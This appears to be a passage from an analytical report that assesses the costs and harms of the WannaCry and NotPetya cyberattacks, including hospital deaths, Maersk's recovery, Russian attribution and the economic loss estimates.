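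A parliamentary committee asked the Department of Health and Social Care to produce its own estimate of the cost by the end of June 2018 (Shepherd, *One year after WannaCry, zero NHS trusts pass cyber security assessment*). The Department's *Securing cyber resilience in health and care*, published in October 2018, put the cost at £92 million, more than 15 times the figure from hospital records.

Most of the difference is the cost of repairing computers, which Ghafur and colleagues did not try to measure. The Department estimated that IT support cost £0.5 million during the attack and £72 million in the weeks afterwards, up to June and July. For the smaller figure, it assumed that each of the 80 trusts needed one extra specialist for five days. For the larger one, it estimated how much help organisations would have needed given their size and how badly the attack had disrupted them. It had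 only a few anecdotal reports of actual costs, and warned that these were not enough for a robust estimate.

The remaining £19 million is for lost patient care, about three times the £5.9 million that Ghafur and colleagues found. The Department assumed that the attack disrupted 1 percent of all NHS care for one week. Smart gives day-to-day health spending as around £110 billion a year, or £2.1 billion a week, and 1 percent of that is £21 million, close to the Department's figure. The Department's estimate covers GPs and other services as well as hospitals but rests on an assumed percentage, while Ghafur and colleagues used observed changes but covered only the infected trusts.

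The £5.9 million is the better estimate of care lost at those trusts, but it is clearly too low as a total cost. Barts Health, a large London trust, put its own cost at about £4.8 million, including lost income and outside experts, which is about four-fifths of the figure for all 34 infected trusts. The true total was probably in the tens of millions of pounds, though by far the largest part of the Department's estimate is also the weakest. The lower GovAI estimate starts from the £5.9 million, which excludes recovery costs.

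### Whether WannaCry killed anyone

NHS organisations reported no cases of harm to patients. This is weak evidence that none occurred, because the auditors relied on trusts to report harm through the usual channels, and Ghafur and colleagues note that staff could not file electronic incident reports while their computers were down. A delayed diagnosis might also take months to cause harm, and nobody would necessarily connect that harm to the attack.

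Ghafur and colleagues looked for extra deaths in emergency departments and found none. Emergency departments nationally recorded 310 deaths in the WannaCry week, slightly below the average for the three months studied. The estimated difference in deaths between infected and uninfected trusts was zero, with a confidence interval of 0.1 deaths per trust per day either way. Over seven days at 25 acute trusts, the upper limit is about 17 extra deaths. This rules out a large rise in emergency-department deaths but not a small one. The count excluded people who died on a ward, in an ambulance or after going home, and Ghafur and colleagues call mortality a crude measure of harm.

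A later study did find a link between WannaCry and deaths. *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality* (Zhang, Ashrafian and colleagues, 2023) tested whether hospitals did better when they could see GPs' records, and included WannaCry only as a factor to adjust for. It used an official index of deaths in hospital or within 30 days of discharge, adjusted for the number expected among such patients. In 2017 the index was 7.3 points higher at trusts that WannaCry had affected, with a confidence interval of 3.4 to 11.1.

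It is hard to believe that WannaCry caused an effect this large. The size of the coefficient suggests a scale on which 100 means the expected number of deaths, so 7.3 points would be about 7 percent more deaths over a whole year. For that to happen, deaths would have had to rise to nearly five times the normal level if the disruption lasted a week, or almost double if it lasted a month, and hospitals would have noticed either increase.

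The affected trusts more likely differed from the others in some way that also raised their death rates. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for staffing, bed occupancy, local poverty and several other factors, but a trust that neglects its computers may also neglect things that are harder to measure. They found no clear association between WannaCry and emergency waiting times or patients' ratings of emergency care, which would be odd if the attack had caused deaths by slowing that care. Checking whether the same trusts already had a higher index in 2016 would help test this explanation. Zhang and colleagues say only that the association deserves further investigation, and do not claim that WannaCry caused the deaths.

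### Deaths in later attacks

The best evidence that ransomware can kill hospital patients comes from the United States. *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) linked a database of attacks on hospitals to claims from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. According to the abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026), the number of patients treated fell by 17 to 24 percent during the first week and recovered within three weeks. Among patients already in hospital when the attack began, in-hospital deaths rose by 34 to 38 percent.

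After an attack, ambulances may take the sickest people elsewhere, which would change a hospital's death rate even if care stayed the same. The focus on patients already in hospital avoids this problem, because the attack could not have influenced where they were admitted. Neprash and colleagues compared the attacked hospitals with others that criminals attacked at least five weeks later, which should resemble them more closely than hospitals that were never attacked. The database may still contain mostly the worst cases, since small attacks can go unreported. Van Alstin, in *Cyberattacks on hospitals have disrupted patient care 65 times since 2022*, describes an American count which found that even some attacks that delayed surgery or diverted ambulances were missing from the federal government's records.

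The effect is small in absolute numbers. About three in 100 hospitalized Medicare patients normally die in hospital, compared with four in 100 during an attack, according to SecureWorld's (2024) description of an earlier version of the study. That version estimated that ransomware killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. The total for patients of all ages would be higher.

The American results are compatible with the English ones. WannaCry reduced admissions at infected trusts by about 6 percent, roughly a quarter to a third of the fall at the American hospitals, so any effect on deaths was probably smaller. Ghafur and colleagues counted deaths only in emergency departments, whereas the American deaths were among patients already admitted. WannaCry could have caused a few deaths on English wards that neither the auditors nor the researchers found.

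English health officials have since linked a death to a different attack. On 3 June 2024 criminals used ransomware against Synnovis, which tests blood for hospitals and GPs in south-east London. Two London trusts cancelled more than 10,000 appointments (The Independent, *Cyber attack on hospitals ‘contributed to patient death’*, 2025), over half of WannaCry's estimated total for the whole country. A year later King's College Hospital confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly during the attack and that a long wait for a blood test result had contributed. Claims Journal (2025) called this the first known case where health officials had publicly confirmed that a cyberattack caused or contributed to a death. The hospital's investigation found several contributing factors, so the patient might have died even without the attack.

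The count of other harm from the Synnovis attack rose over time. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Patient Death Linked to NHS Cyber-Attack*, early reports recorded no serious harm, but by 2025 the official figures included two cases of severe harm and more than 120 of low harm among nearly 600 safety incidents. The local health board later counted 170 patients harmed, most of them slightly, according to Cyber Daily. The auditors' finding that nobody had reported harm from WannaCry came within months of that attack, a stage at which the Synnovis figures would also have looked reassuring.

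Other individual cases are harder to judge. In 2019 ransomware locked an Alabama hospital out of its computers for eight days, and a lawsuit alleged that staff missed signs of a baby's distress because they could not see the fetal heart monitor. According to *Media Framing and Portrayals of Ransomware Impacts on Informatics, Employees, and Patients*, the baby suffered brain damage and died nine months later. The parties have since settled, which does not establish what caused the death.

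*Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) lists 316 harms, drawn from Reddit posts and 59 studies of attacks in 13 countries. The list shows which patients are most at risk, such as people with strokes or major injuries, who need treatment quickly, and cancer patients whose radiotherapy machines stop working. It cannot show how many people cyberattacks have killed, because the studies measured things too different to combine into one estimate and well over half of the harms came from Reddit posts.

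## NotPetya: how it spread and how Maersk recovered

WannaCry searched the internet at random and infected whatever unpatched machines it found. The hackers behind NotPetya instead broke into the maker of M.E.Doc, a tax program that most Ukrainian businesses used, and delivered their worm through that program. Once inside a company, NotPetya could also take over patched computers, so Microsoft's March update gave only partial protection.

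### The tax software

M.E.Doc is an accounting program that connects businesses to Ukraine's tax system. *NotPetya*, a Columbia University case study (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021), puts the program's users at about one million businesses, or 80 percent of those in Ukraine. Foreign companies with Ukrainian offices also had to file Ukrainian taxes, so many of them ran it.

Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma* describes how Sandworm prepared for the attack. In December 2016 the group released an earlier worm that could spread across a network and encrypt data. Over the next six months it adapted existing ransomware called Petya, which gave NotPetya its name. Early in 2017 it also tested delivery through a software supplier by using malware against two financial institutions. Intellect Service, the family firm that makes M.E.Doc, was easy to attack. Ukrainian authorities confirmed that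 at least one of its servers had not been updated since February 2013.

The attackers were inside the firm by the middle of April. The security company ESET examined every M.E.Doc update from 2017 and found a *backdoor*, a hidden means of access, in the updates of 14 April, 15 May and 22 June. ESET's *Analysis of TeleBots’ cunning backdoor* (2017) explains why nobody noticed. The attackers had added their code to a legitimate 5-megabyte component of a program that takes up about 1.5 gigabytes. The code hid its messages in M.E.Doc's regular checks for updates, so it contacted no suspicious server. These messages sent the attackers email passwords and the official registration number of each organisation using the program, and the attackers could send back any command.

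The attackers first used the M.E.Doc backdoor to spread ransomware on 18 May, but the program, called XData, reached only 134 victims. ESET suggests the number was low because M.E.Doc had released a clean update the day before, so most users no longer had the backdoor.

The attackers did not repeat that mistake in June. Investigators from the network equipment maker Cisco arrived in Ukraine two days after the attack and examined the firm's records. SecurityWeek's *NotPetya Operators Accessed M.E.Doc Server Using Stolen Credentials* recounts that M.E.Doc had at first repeatedly denied a break-in, but the firm gave Cisco full access. Cisco Talos' *The MeDoc Connection* reconstructs the day from the server's logs. Just before noon in Kyiv on 27 June, somebody logged in with an administrator's stolen password. By 12:12 p.m. the intruder had changed the update server so that it forwarded every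 request to a computer the attackers controlled. Copies of M.E.Doc with the backdoor checked for instructions every two minutes, and the attackers' computer could now send them NotPetya. The attackers restored the original settings at about 3:30 p.m. and wiped their own computer that evening.

The evidence from Cisco and ESET suggests that the update of 22 June installed only the backdoor and that the attackers sent NotPetya through it on 27 June. If so, they had five days to see which organisations they had reached before deciding to go ahead. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), a study for the US Department of Energy based on public accounts, gives a less likely sequence, in which NotPetya arrived with the update and lay dormant for five days.

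### Inside the network

On each new computer, NotPetya searched the memory for passwords. It used a version of Mimikatz, a tool that the French programmer Benjamin Delpy wrote in 2011 to demonstrate a weakness in Windows. A Windows feature called WDigest kept logged-in users' encrypted passwords in memory along with the key to decrypt them, so Mimikatz could recover the passwords.

Suppose an office has 200 computers, all fully patched except one. A technician whose password works on all 200 logs in to the unpatched one. If NotPetya infects that computer, it can recover the technician's password and log in to the other 199. It copies itself to each of them through ordinary file sharing and runs the copy with Windows tools that administrators use to manage computers remotely. The patch does not protect those 199 computers because this method does not use the flaw that the patch fixed.

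On the day of the attack, Microsoft's *New ransomware, old techniques* (2017) warned that a single infected machine could affect a whole network. The *Live Incident Blog* of NCC Group, a British security company, said that patching alone would not stop the spread. Turning off Windows' remote management tools was not a good answer either. Microsoft's *Overview of Petya, a rapid cyberattack* (2018) says that an organisation needs at least one of them, and that an intruder with a stolen password can use whichever one remains.

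NotPetya also carried EternalBlue and a related NSA exploit, EternalRomance, as fallbacks. Microsoft's *Advanced Threat Analytics security research network technical analysis* (2017) shows that the worm tried them on a machine only after its other methods had failed there. In Vice's *NotPetya ushered in a new era of malware*, the security researcher Roel Schouwenberg argues that the attack would have been about as successful without EternalBlue. He points out that professional security testers preferred password tools for moving around a network. But he doesn't say how many machines NotPetya took over by each method, and EternalBlue could have mattered a good deal in networks where the first infected computer held no useful password.

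If Schouwenberg is right, NotPetya is much weaker evidence than WannaCry for the GovAI view that the exploit is the hardest part of a worm to obtain. Mimikatz was already public, and the hard part for Sandworm would have been getting control of M.E.Doc's updates, which required access to the supplier and probably to its source code.

After spreading, NotPetya restarted the computer and encrypted the disk while displaying a false message that Windows was repairing it. It then demanded $300 in Bitcoin, but paying could not bring the data back. Maschmeyer writes that the payment address did not exist, but this must be wrong, because Minárik records that the attackers had collected about $10,000 by 4 July.

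The ransom demand was probably a disguise. Earlier in 2017 Cisco had blocked an openly destructive program that hackers were using against Ukrainian organisations, and the hackers then switched to ransomware. They may have found that ransomware destroyed data just as well. Schouwenberg thinks the disguise was also politically useful, because governments respond more slowly to an attack that looks like crime than to one that is plainly sabotage.

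### How it reached other countries

NotPetya spread only to computers it could reach from inside an infected network, whereas WannaCry searched the internet for victims and was still infecting new ones years later. Cisco's monitoring supports this account of NotPetya, since it recorded no newly infected organisations outside the three hours and twenty minutes when the attackers controlled the update server.

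The worm nonetheless crossed borders through company networks. A multinational often connects all its offices to one private network, so that staff in Copenhagen can open a file stored in Odessa. NotPetya could spread between the two cities as if they shared a local network. Foreign companies lost computers all over the world mainly because one of their Ukrainian offices ran M.E.Doc.

Some victims had no obvious connection to Ukraine, including Heritage Valley, a group of hospitals and clinics in Pennsylvania. Cisco noticed such cases early on but still concluded that every outbreak had started from M.E.Doc. Both can be true if the worm passed between organisations that had linked their networks, for instance so that a supplier could provide a service.

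Maschmeyer reports victims in 65 countries, citing an anonymous adviser to the Ukrainian government. Most infections were in Ukraine. The usual estimate is 75 percent, which ESET published on the day of the attack. Minárik gives 80 percent.

### Effects in Ukraine

Within hours NotPetya had disabled computers at Ukrainian banks, transport hubs and government offices. The radiation monitoring system at the Chernobyl nuclear plant went offline. Halstead and Righetti cite several examples from *Sandworm*, a 2019 book by the journalist Andy Greenberg. One bank lost 90 percent of its computers, and the post office lost 70 percent even though staff tried to shut machines down once they discovered the attack. At one group of hospitals the worm encrypted almost every Windows computer.

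These cases show how thoroughly NotPetya could destroy a network, but national totals are much less certain. Ukraine's cyber police confirmed more than 2,000 affected companies. The most common estimate of affected computers is 500,000, which one anonymous expert extrapolated from the companies he had helped. If both numbers were right, each affected company would have lost about 250 computers on average, which is a lot given that many of the tax program's users were small businesses. Either the police missed many victims or the expert's estimate is too high, perhaps because he had worked mainly with large firms.

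A Ukrainian official estimated that NotPetya wiped 10 percent of the country's computers and that half of these were beyond recovery. This agrees with the expert's figure only if Ukraine had about five million computers, or one for every eight people. The world had roughly one for every four. At that rate, 10 percent of Ukraine's computers would be about a million, twice the expert's estimate. The official implied that people got the other half working again, but it is unclear whether they recovered the data or only reinstalled Windows.

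Ukraine's finance minister estimated that the attack cost the country 0.5 percent of its gross domestic product (GDP). Maschmeyer treats this as a measured fall in output for 2017 and concludes from it that NotPetya shifted the balance of power towards Russia. His source is a Ukrainian news article dated 8 July 2017, eleven days after the attack, which was too early to measure its effect on the year's output. The head of the cyber police said in the same article that such calculations were rather arbitrary and that investigators still did not know exactly what the virus had done. Halstead and Righetti also consider the figure unreliable. It may be roughly right, but it was a guess made during the emergency and cannot support a claim about the balance of power.

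### Seventeen terminals on paper

The best-documented victim is the Danish shipping company Maersk. In 2017 it managed 76 ports and about 800 vessels, with nearly a fifth of the world's shipping capacity. It had M.E.Doc on a computer in its Odessa office.

An administrator logged in to that computer on 26 June, the day before the attack, according to Idaho National Laboratory. NotPetya recovered the administrator's password and used it to spread through Maersk's worldwide network in seven minutes. It had encrypted the infected machines within about an hour. Staff needed around two hours to disconnect the whole network, too late to save most of it.

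Maersk's IT managers had already warned the company about the weaknesses that made this possible: slow patching, old software, including servers that still ran Windows 2000, and a lack of barriers between parts of the network. The IT staff had planned and budgeted for a redesign. It never went ahead because, as Steinberg and colleagues explain, the work did not count towards the targets that determined IT executives' pay. Network barriers would probably have helped most, because they could have confined the worm to Maersk's Ukrainian operation even after it had the password.

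Seventeen of the 76 ports stopped working normally. Their cranes and gates took instructions from ordinary Windows computers, so NotPetya needed no special code to attack them. Some of the ships in port carried more than 15,000 containers, and terminal staff had no easy way to find out where each one should go next. Refrigerated containers needed temporary power to keep their contents from spoiling. Truck drivers queued for hours outside ports where staff could not tell them when to come back. The worm also affected the shipboard computers that crews used to communicate with the ports.

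The booking system was down as well, so customers could not place new orders, which were Maersk's main source of income. After several days, employees began taking bookings through WhatsApp and Gmail and recording them on paper.

Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, later said that volume had fallen by only about 20 percent, which means the company handled about 80 percent of its usual cargo largely by hand. No independent source confirms this figure. It also probably includes containers that were already at sea when the attack began, so it may reflect how long shipping takes more than how well paper can replace computers.

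### The server in Ghana

Maersk ran the recovery from an emergency centre in Britain with help from the consulting firm Deloitte. As many as 600 people worked there at a time. They found backups for most servers but no working copy of a *domain controller*, a server that keeps a map of the network and decides which users may open which systems. Without one, they could not easily put the restored servers back into use.

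Maersk had about 150 domain controllers around the world, all holding the same information, so staff could restore a failed one from any of the others. This is a sensible defence against fires and failed disks, which usually affect one place at a time, but NotPetya destroyed all the controllers it could reach within the same hour. Maersk had no separate copy because it had relied on the controllers to back each other up.

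After calling hundreds of IT staff around the world, the team found one intact controller in Ghana. A power cut had taken that office off the network before NotPetya arrived. The office's internet connection was too slow to send the data to Britain, so a Ghanaian employee carried the hard drive to Nigeria and handed it to a colleague, who flew with it to Britain.

Most of Maersk's servers had backups, so Halstead and Righetti overstate the danger when they write that NotPetya came close to wiping all of the company's data. Maersk did come close to losing the information it needed to make those backups usable quickly. If the power had not failed in Ghana, Maersk's staff would probably have had to rebuild the domain controllers' records by hand and spend more weeks without normal computer systems.

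Snabe said at the World Economic Forum in Davos that Maersk had reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days, and that this would normally take six months (Shepherd, *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack*). Idaho National Laboratory puts the figures at 3,500 servers and 49,000 computers, and says that Maersk restored its global applications after 13 days. It also says that Maersk had 6,200 servers in total. If that is right, more than 40 percent of them survived or were recoverable, and Snabe exaggerated when he said that Maersk had to reinstall its entire infrastructure.

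Maersk was also not back to normal after the ten days. Terminals took more than a week to work at all regularly, and employees waited almost two weeks to get their PCs back. Steinberg and colleagues put the full recovery at nearly two months. But Maersk had its main systems running again within two weeks of losing almost all of them, which limited how long its customers and suppliers were disrupted.

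### Attribution to Russia

Within days, ESET linked the attack to a group it called TeleBots, which had carried out similar attacks through Ukrainian software suppliers. Other companies call the same group Sandworm, and security companies had already connected it to the power cuts hackers caused in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016. In February 2018 the United States publicly blamed Russia for the attack. Britain, Australia and Ukraine also condemned Russia. Kerttunen and Hemmelskamp (2023) note that several governments also named Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, as responsible.

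The United States imposed sanctions on Russian officials, including the GRU's leadership. In October 2020 a grand jury in Pittsburgh indicted six officers of Unit 74455. The charges, announced in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged*, included conspiracy, computer hacking, wire fraud and identity theft. The department accused four of the six, Yuriy Andrienko, Sergey Detistov, Pavel Frolov and Petr Pliskin, of writing parts of NotPetya. The indictment also covered attacks on Ukraine's power grid, the 2017 French election and the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics.

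Prosecutors brought the case in Pittsburgh because Heritage Valley is in western Pennsylvania. Its two hospitals and dozens of other sites lost patient histories and laboratory records. The computer systems for surgery, heart care and radiology were down for about a week, and some administrative systems for almost a month. The U.S. Department of Justice described this as a threat to public health but did not allege that anyone had died.

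The six officers live in Russia, so they are unlikely to face trial, and the charges remain accusations. But the attribution is well supported. Several governments and security companies agree on it, the companies published technical evidence that others could check, and no rival explanation has comparable support.

### Accident or accepted risk

Russia had an obvious reason to damage Ukraine's economy, because the two countries had been fighting since 2014. It is less clear whether the GRU also meant to damage companies such as Maersk.

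Maschmeyer argues that the foreign damage was an accident. He thinks Sandworm built the worm quickly and for maximum scale, and so gave up control over where it went. He cites ESET's early judgement that the attackers had underestimated how far the worm would spread. NotPetya also hit Rosneft and Gazprom, two large energy companies controlled by the Russian state, and Sandworm is unlikely to have targeted them deliberately.

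Maschmeyer finds further support in BadRabbit, which Sandworm released in October 2017. It used much of NotPetya's code, but its encryption was reversible and it spread only when visitors to certain websites accepted a fake software update. It hit about 200 targets. These limits look like an attempt to avoid another NotPetya, but Maschmeyer dates the start of work on BadRabbit to around September 2016, nine months before NotPetya struck. Sandworm may therefore have planned some of them before it saw how NotPetya spread.

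Maschmeyer's argument also relies on a misreading of the ESET analysis he cites. The analysis dates M.E.Doc's clean update to 17 May, almost six weeks before NotPetya. The update disrupted the XData attack and made it smaller, but it did not disrupt NotPetya. Maschmeyer places the update only days before NotPetya, writes that it took the attackers by surprise, and treats this as a sign that they had lost control.

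Schouwenberg disagrees. He sees no sign that the attackers tried to spare foreign organisations, and he thinks that people who knew Ukraine so well must have known that foreign companies used M.E.Doc. Cisco Talos similarly concluded that the targets were Ukraine and the organisations that chose to do business there. Steinberg and colleagues describe the attack as a punishment meant to discourage foreign companies from staying. On this reading, causing losses like Maersk's was at least part of the attackers' aim.

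The backdoor is the best evidence that the attackers knew whom they would hit. Every time a copy of M.E.Doc checked for instructions, it sent the registration number of the organisation using it. The attackers could have looked up these numbers and withheld NotPetya from foreign companies' offices, but nothing suggests that they did. The attack also exposed a secret route into most of Ukraine's businesses that they could otherwise have kept for spying, which makes it hard to believe they intended only a minor disruption.

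But the attackers could identify Maersk's Ukrainian business from a registration number without knowing that its computer in Odessa was connected to port terminals around the world. They might have found this out by exploring Maersk's network through the backdoor, but there is no public evidence that they did. They left out WannaCry's method of searching the internet, which would have been easy to include and would have spread the damage much further. Schouwenberg's claim that they made no attempt to limit the attack therefore goes too far, although they limited it to company networks and not to Ukraine.

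The attackers probably expected to hit foreign companies' Ukrainian offices and accepted that some of the damage would spread, but did not foresee how much. Schouwenberg concedes that nobody outside the GRU can prove its motive without seeing its plans. He also suggests that the GRU included EternalBlue to embarrass the NSA, but the exploit was useful enough to include anyway because it worked when stolen passwords failed.

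## What NotPetya cost and who paid

Most accounts of NotPetya put its worldwide cost at $10 billion or more. The figure comes from a 2018 Wired article by the journalist Andy Greenberg, who attributes "more than $10 billion" to a White House assessment (quoted by the blogger Xanni, 2018). Tom Bossert, President Trump's most senior cybersecurity official at the time of the attack, confirmed the figure to the magazine. Halstead and Righetti note that no calculation behind it is public. It is therefore unclear how the White House treated losses in Ukraine, or whether it included losses to the customers of infected organisations.

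*Direct loss* falls on the infected organisations, which lose sales and pay to repair their computers. *Indirect loss* falls on their customers, suppliers and consumers. For example, a factory suffers an indirect loss if it stops because a courier company with infected computers has mislaid its parts.

### What the companies reported

The first estimates were far lower. Five weeks after the attack, Reuters' *Cyber ‘Worm’ Attack Hits Global Corporate Earnings* (2017) cited an $850 million estimate from Cyence, a firm that helps insurers measure cyber risk. Merck had warned a week earlier that it did not yet know its full costs. Later in 2017 the security company Cybereason added up companies' disclosed losses and reached $1.2 billion. The Council on Foreign Relations reported that total but thought the real costs were probably much higher.

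*Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020), a study by three Federal Reserve economists, has a fuller list. They searched company filings with the US securities regulator and checked more than 4,500 newspaper articles by hand. They left out firms in Ukraine and Russia, government agencies and companies without public accounts. Eight firms remained, with reported costs of $1.8 billion.

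| Company | Reported cost | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Merck (drugs) | $670 million | Lost sales, production problems and repairs |
| FedEx (courier) | $400 million | Lost revenue and repairs at its European business, TNT Express |
| Maersk (shipping) | $300 million | Lost revenue, repairs and other exceptional costs |
| Mondelez (food) | $180 million | $84 million for investigation and repairs, plus lost sales |
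| Reckitt Benckiser (consumer goods) | $117 million | Stoppages in production, shipping and invoicing |
| Nuance (medical transcription) | $92 million | $68 million in lost revenue and $24 million for repairs |
| Beiersdorf (skin care) | $43 million | Delayed sales, outside experts and other costs |
| WPP (advertising) | $15 million | Costs before insurance |

WPP lost relatively little because it had never fully connected its computer systems. Maersk, which ran a single worldwide network with few internal barriers, lost twenty times as much.

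The $1.8 billion combines lost sales with repair costs, but a company's lost profit is smaller than its lost sales because it also spends less on materials and delivery. In the first half of 2017, for example, the attack reduced sales at the French building-materials company Saint-Gobain by $258 million but operating income by only $76 million. In an October 2020 draft, Crosignani and colleagues listed the company's expected total loss as $387 million. They later dropped Saint-Gobain because they had no data on its customers before the attack.

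Reports often put Merck's loss at $870 million instead of $670 million. Both figures can be worked out from Merck's *2017 Form 10-K*, its annual report to the securities regulator. In 2017 the company lost about $260 million of sales because it could not fill orders. Production problems and repairs cost another $285 million after insurers paid $45 million. Merck also ran short of Gardasil 9, a vaccine against the virus that causes cervical cancer, partly because of the shutdown and partly because demand was unexpectedly high. It borrowed doses from a US government stockpile, which reduced its sales by $125 million. These three items add up to $670 million. The $870 million figure includes a further $200 million of sales that Merck expected to lose in 2018.

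Neither figure was the final cost. Merck reported a year later that it had lost $150 million of sales in 2018, not $200 million. It had also replaced the borrowed vaccines and recorded the $125 million as sales after all. Over the two years, the attack cost Merck about $695 million after insurance, or $740 million before it. That was less than 1 percent of its sales in that period.

These losses alone almost certainly take NotPetya past the $1 billion threshold in California law, but they are far below the White House's estimate of $10 billion. Adding Saint-Gobain's losses and the Ukrainian finance minister's rough estimate for his country, which Halstead and Righetti convert to $560 million, brings the total to a little under $2.8 billion. If the White House was right, more than $7 billion fell on infected organisations not listed here or on businesses that NotPetya never infected.

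### The effect on customers

Crosignani and colleagues tried to measure the second group. They used a database of business relationships to identify 233 customers and 320 suppliers of the eight infected firms. They compared each with companies of similar size in the same country and industry that did no business with any of the eight.

In one example, two American manufacturers of medical equipment use different shipping companies, one Maersk and the other Evergreen Marine. Maersk has an office in Ukraine, and in the example Evergreen does not. The first manufacturer suffers from NotPetya only because it ships with Maersk, so a difference in how the two fare is unlikely to reflect how well either protected its own computers.

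The researchers used difference-in-differences, as in the study of English hospitals after WannaCry, and measured profit before interest and tax as a share of total assets from 2014 to 2018. If profit at customers of the infected firms fell from 6 percent of assets to 5 percent while similar companies stayed at 6 percent, the estimated effect would be a fall of one percentage point.

The estimate was a fall of 1.3 percentage points, about a quarter of what a typical company in the sample earned. Other comparison groups gave falls of 1.0 to 1.5 points, and the companies being compared had followed similar trends before the attack. But the estimate is imprecise, since its standard error of 0.6 points implies a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly 0.1 to 2.5 points.

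Customers that could turn to other suppliers did much better. Those with one to four suppliers in the infected firm's industry lost 2.9 points, while those with five or more had no measurable loss. The loss was also larger when the infected firm spent heavily on research, which Crosignani and colleagues treat as a sign that its products were hard to replace.

The infected firms' suppliers had no statistically significant loss, perhaps because they could keep delivering or sell to other buyers. The estimated effect on the customers' customers was zero. The damage therefore seems to have spread only to the infected firms' direct customers.

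The size of the effect is hard to believe, though, and one near the lower end of the confidence interval is more plausible. Losing a quarter of a company's profit in both 2017 and 2018 adds up to losing six months' profit. The infected firms typically stopped work for only three or four weeks, and most customers presumably had many other suppliers in other industries. A missing component can sometimes stop a production line, but the eight firms also sold biscuits, skin cream and advertising, which are less likely to do so.

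### Where the $7.3 billion comes from

Crosignani and colleagues estimate that the customers lost $7.3 billion in total, four times the direct loss, and call this conservative. The figure measures lost profit, since the calculation starts from earnings before interest and tax, but Halstead and Righetti call it revenue in their main text and profit in an appendix. The direct losses include a lot of lost revenue, so the fourfold comparison mixes two measures.

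The economists seem to have made a more serious mistake when they turned their result into dollars, applying a percentage to profits when it should have applied to assets. They explain in a footnote that they combined the 1.3-point estimate with the number of customers in each of four size groups and those customers' average assets and profitability. Their summary table implies about 215 customers in a given year, with combined assets of roughly $9.1 trillion and annual profits of roughly $560 billion. A loss of 1.3 percent of those profits is $7.3 billion, which matches the published figure. But the estimated fall was 1.3 percentage points *of assets*, or about $118 billion a year.

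The corrected total is not believable either, because it would be a fifth of all these companies' profits and more than ten times the White House figure. The method weights every company equally, but the largest quarter of the customers held about 80 percent of the assets. The dollar total therefore depends almost entirely on a few dozen very large companies, and an average over companies of all sizes does not show how much they lost. They may have lost very little if they had many alternative suppliers.

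The study is reasonable evidence that NotPetya hurt customers with few alternatives, but weak evidence for $7.3 billion or any other total. Its October 2020 draft put the customers' loss at $10 billion. That estimate does not support the White House figure, because it excluded the infected firms' own losses and the economists later revised it.

### Too high or too low

Halstead and Righetti add the direct and indirect losses to get $9.1 billion, or about $12.4 billion in 2026 dollars. They do not mention the problem with the conversion, but they give other reasons the total could be too high or too low.

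The estimate may be too high because one company's loss can be another's gain. If a shop runs out of Mondelez biscuits and its customers buy a different brand, Mondelez loses a sale but the economy loses little. Comparing victims with similar companies can inflate the estimate further, because some of those companies may have picked up the lost business, which widens the gap. Some sales were only delayed. Beiersdorf said that €35 million of sales had moved from the second quarter to the third. Repair costs, however, are a loss to the economy as a whole.

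The estimate may be too low because it leaves out governments and all Ukrainian companies, even though about three-quarters of the infections were in Ukraine. After adjusting for this and for Ukraine's lower incomes, Halstead and Righetti estimate $17 billion.

They also make a separate estimate that starts from Ukraine. Dividing the finance minister's $560 million by 500,000 infected computers gives about $1,100 per computer, which they then scale by each country's income per person. Germany's was 17 times Ukraine's, so they assume an infection there cost 17 times as much. The total for all affected countries is $2.6 billion. This method avoids the difficulties with customers' profits, but it depends on two of the least reliable numbers about the attack, a minister's guess at the damage and one anonymous expert's extrapolation of the number of infected computers.

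Halstead and Righetti say they give more weight to the adjusted version of the Federal Reserve economists' estimate, $17 billion, but they settle on about $10 billion. Elsewhere they give a range of $3 billion to $10 billion.

The cost per infected computer is a rough check on the $10 billion total. Merck had over 40,000 infected machines, according to the New Jersey Appellate Division's *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Ace American Insurance Company* (2023), so its loss before insurance was about $18,000 per machine. Maersk's was about $6,000. If a quarter of Halstead and Righetti's 664,000 infections were outside Ukraine and the total cost was $10 billion, each foreign infection cost about $60,000, about three times Merck's figure. This is possible only if indirect losses were very large or there were many more foreign infections than they assume.

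NotPetya probably cost several billion dollars. Direct losses of $2 billion to $3 billion are fairly well documented, although part of that is lost revenue rather than lost profit. The rest of the total depends mostly on customers' losses, which nobody has measured well. A total of $10 billion is possible, but the agreement between the White House and GovAI on that figure doesn't justify much confidence in it, because the White House published no method and GovAI relies on a doubtful conversion.

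Any total in dollars also understates the harm in Ukraine, which on these figures had most of the infections but perhaps a twentieth of the cost. Halstead and Righetti point out that losing a given sum hurts a poor person more than a rich one, so Ukraine may have suffered most of the loss of wellbeing even if most of the money was lost elsewhere.

### How companies absorbed the loss

Shareholders of the infected firms bore some of the cost. Share prices fell about 5 percent on average when the firms disclosed the damage.

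Customers that lost profits mostly responded by borrowing. Crosignani and colleagues used confidential records of loans by large American banks, which covered 85 of the customers. Many companies have a *credit line*, which lets them borrow up to a set limit whenever they need to. The banks did not change these limits after the attack, but the affected customers used 4.5 to 8.4 percentage points more of their credit lines than similar companies did. They also paid higher interest because the banks thought they had become more likely to default, although they were no more likely than other companies to miss payments.

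With this borrowing and their own cash, the customers avoided significant cuts in jobs or investment. The attack came when the economy was growing and banks were willing to lend. The same attack during a financial crisis could have led to layoffs and cancelled projects.

The infected firms may have kept losing business after 2017, and their estimates of what the attack cost them that year would not include those later losses. Within six months, affected customers had added 13 to 15 percent more new suppliers in the infected firm's industry than similar companies had. In 2018 they were also more likely to stop buying from the infected firm.

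### Merck against its insurers

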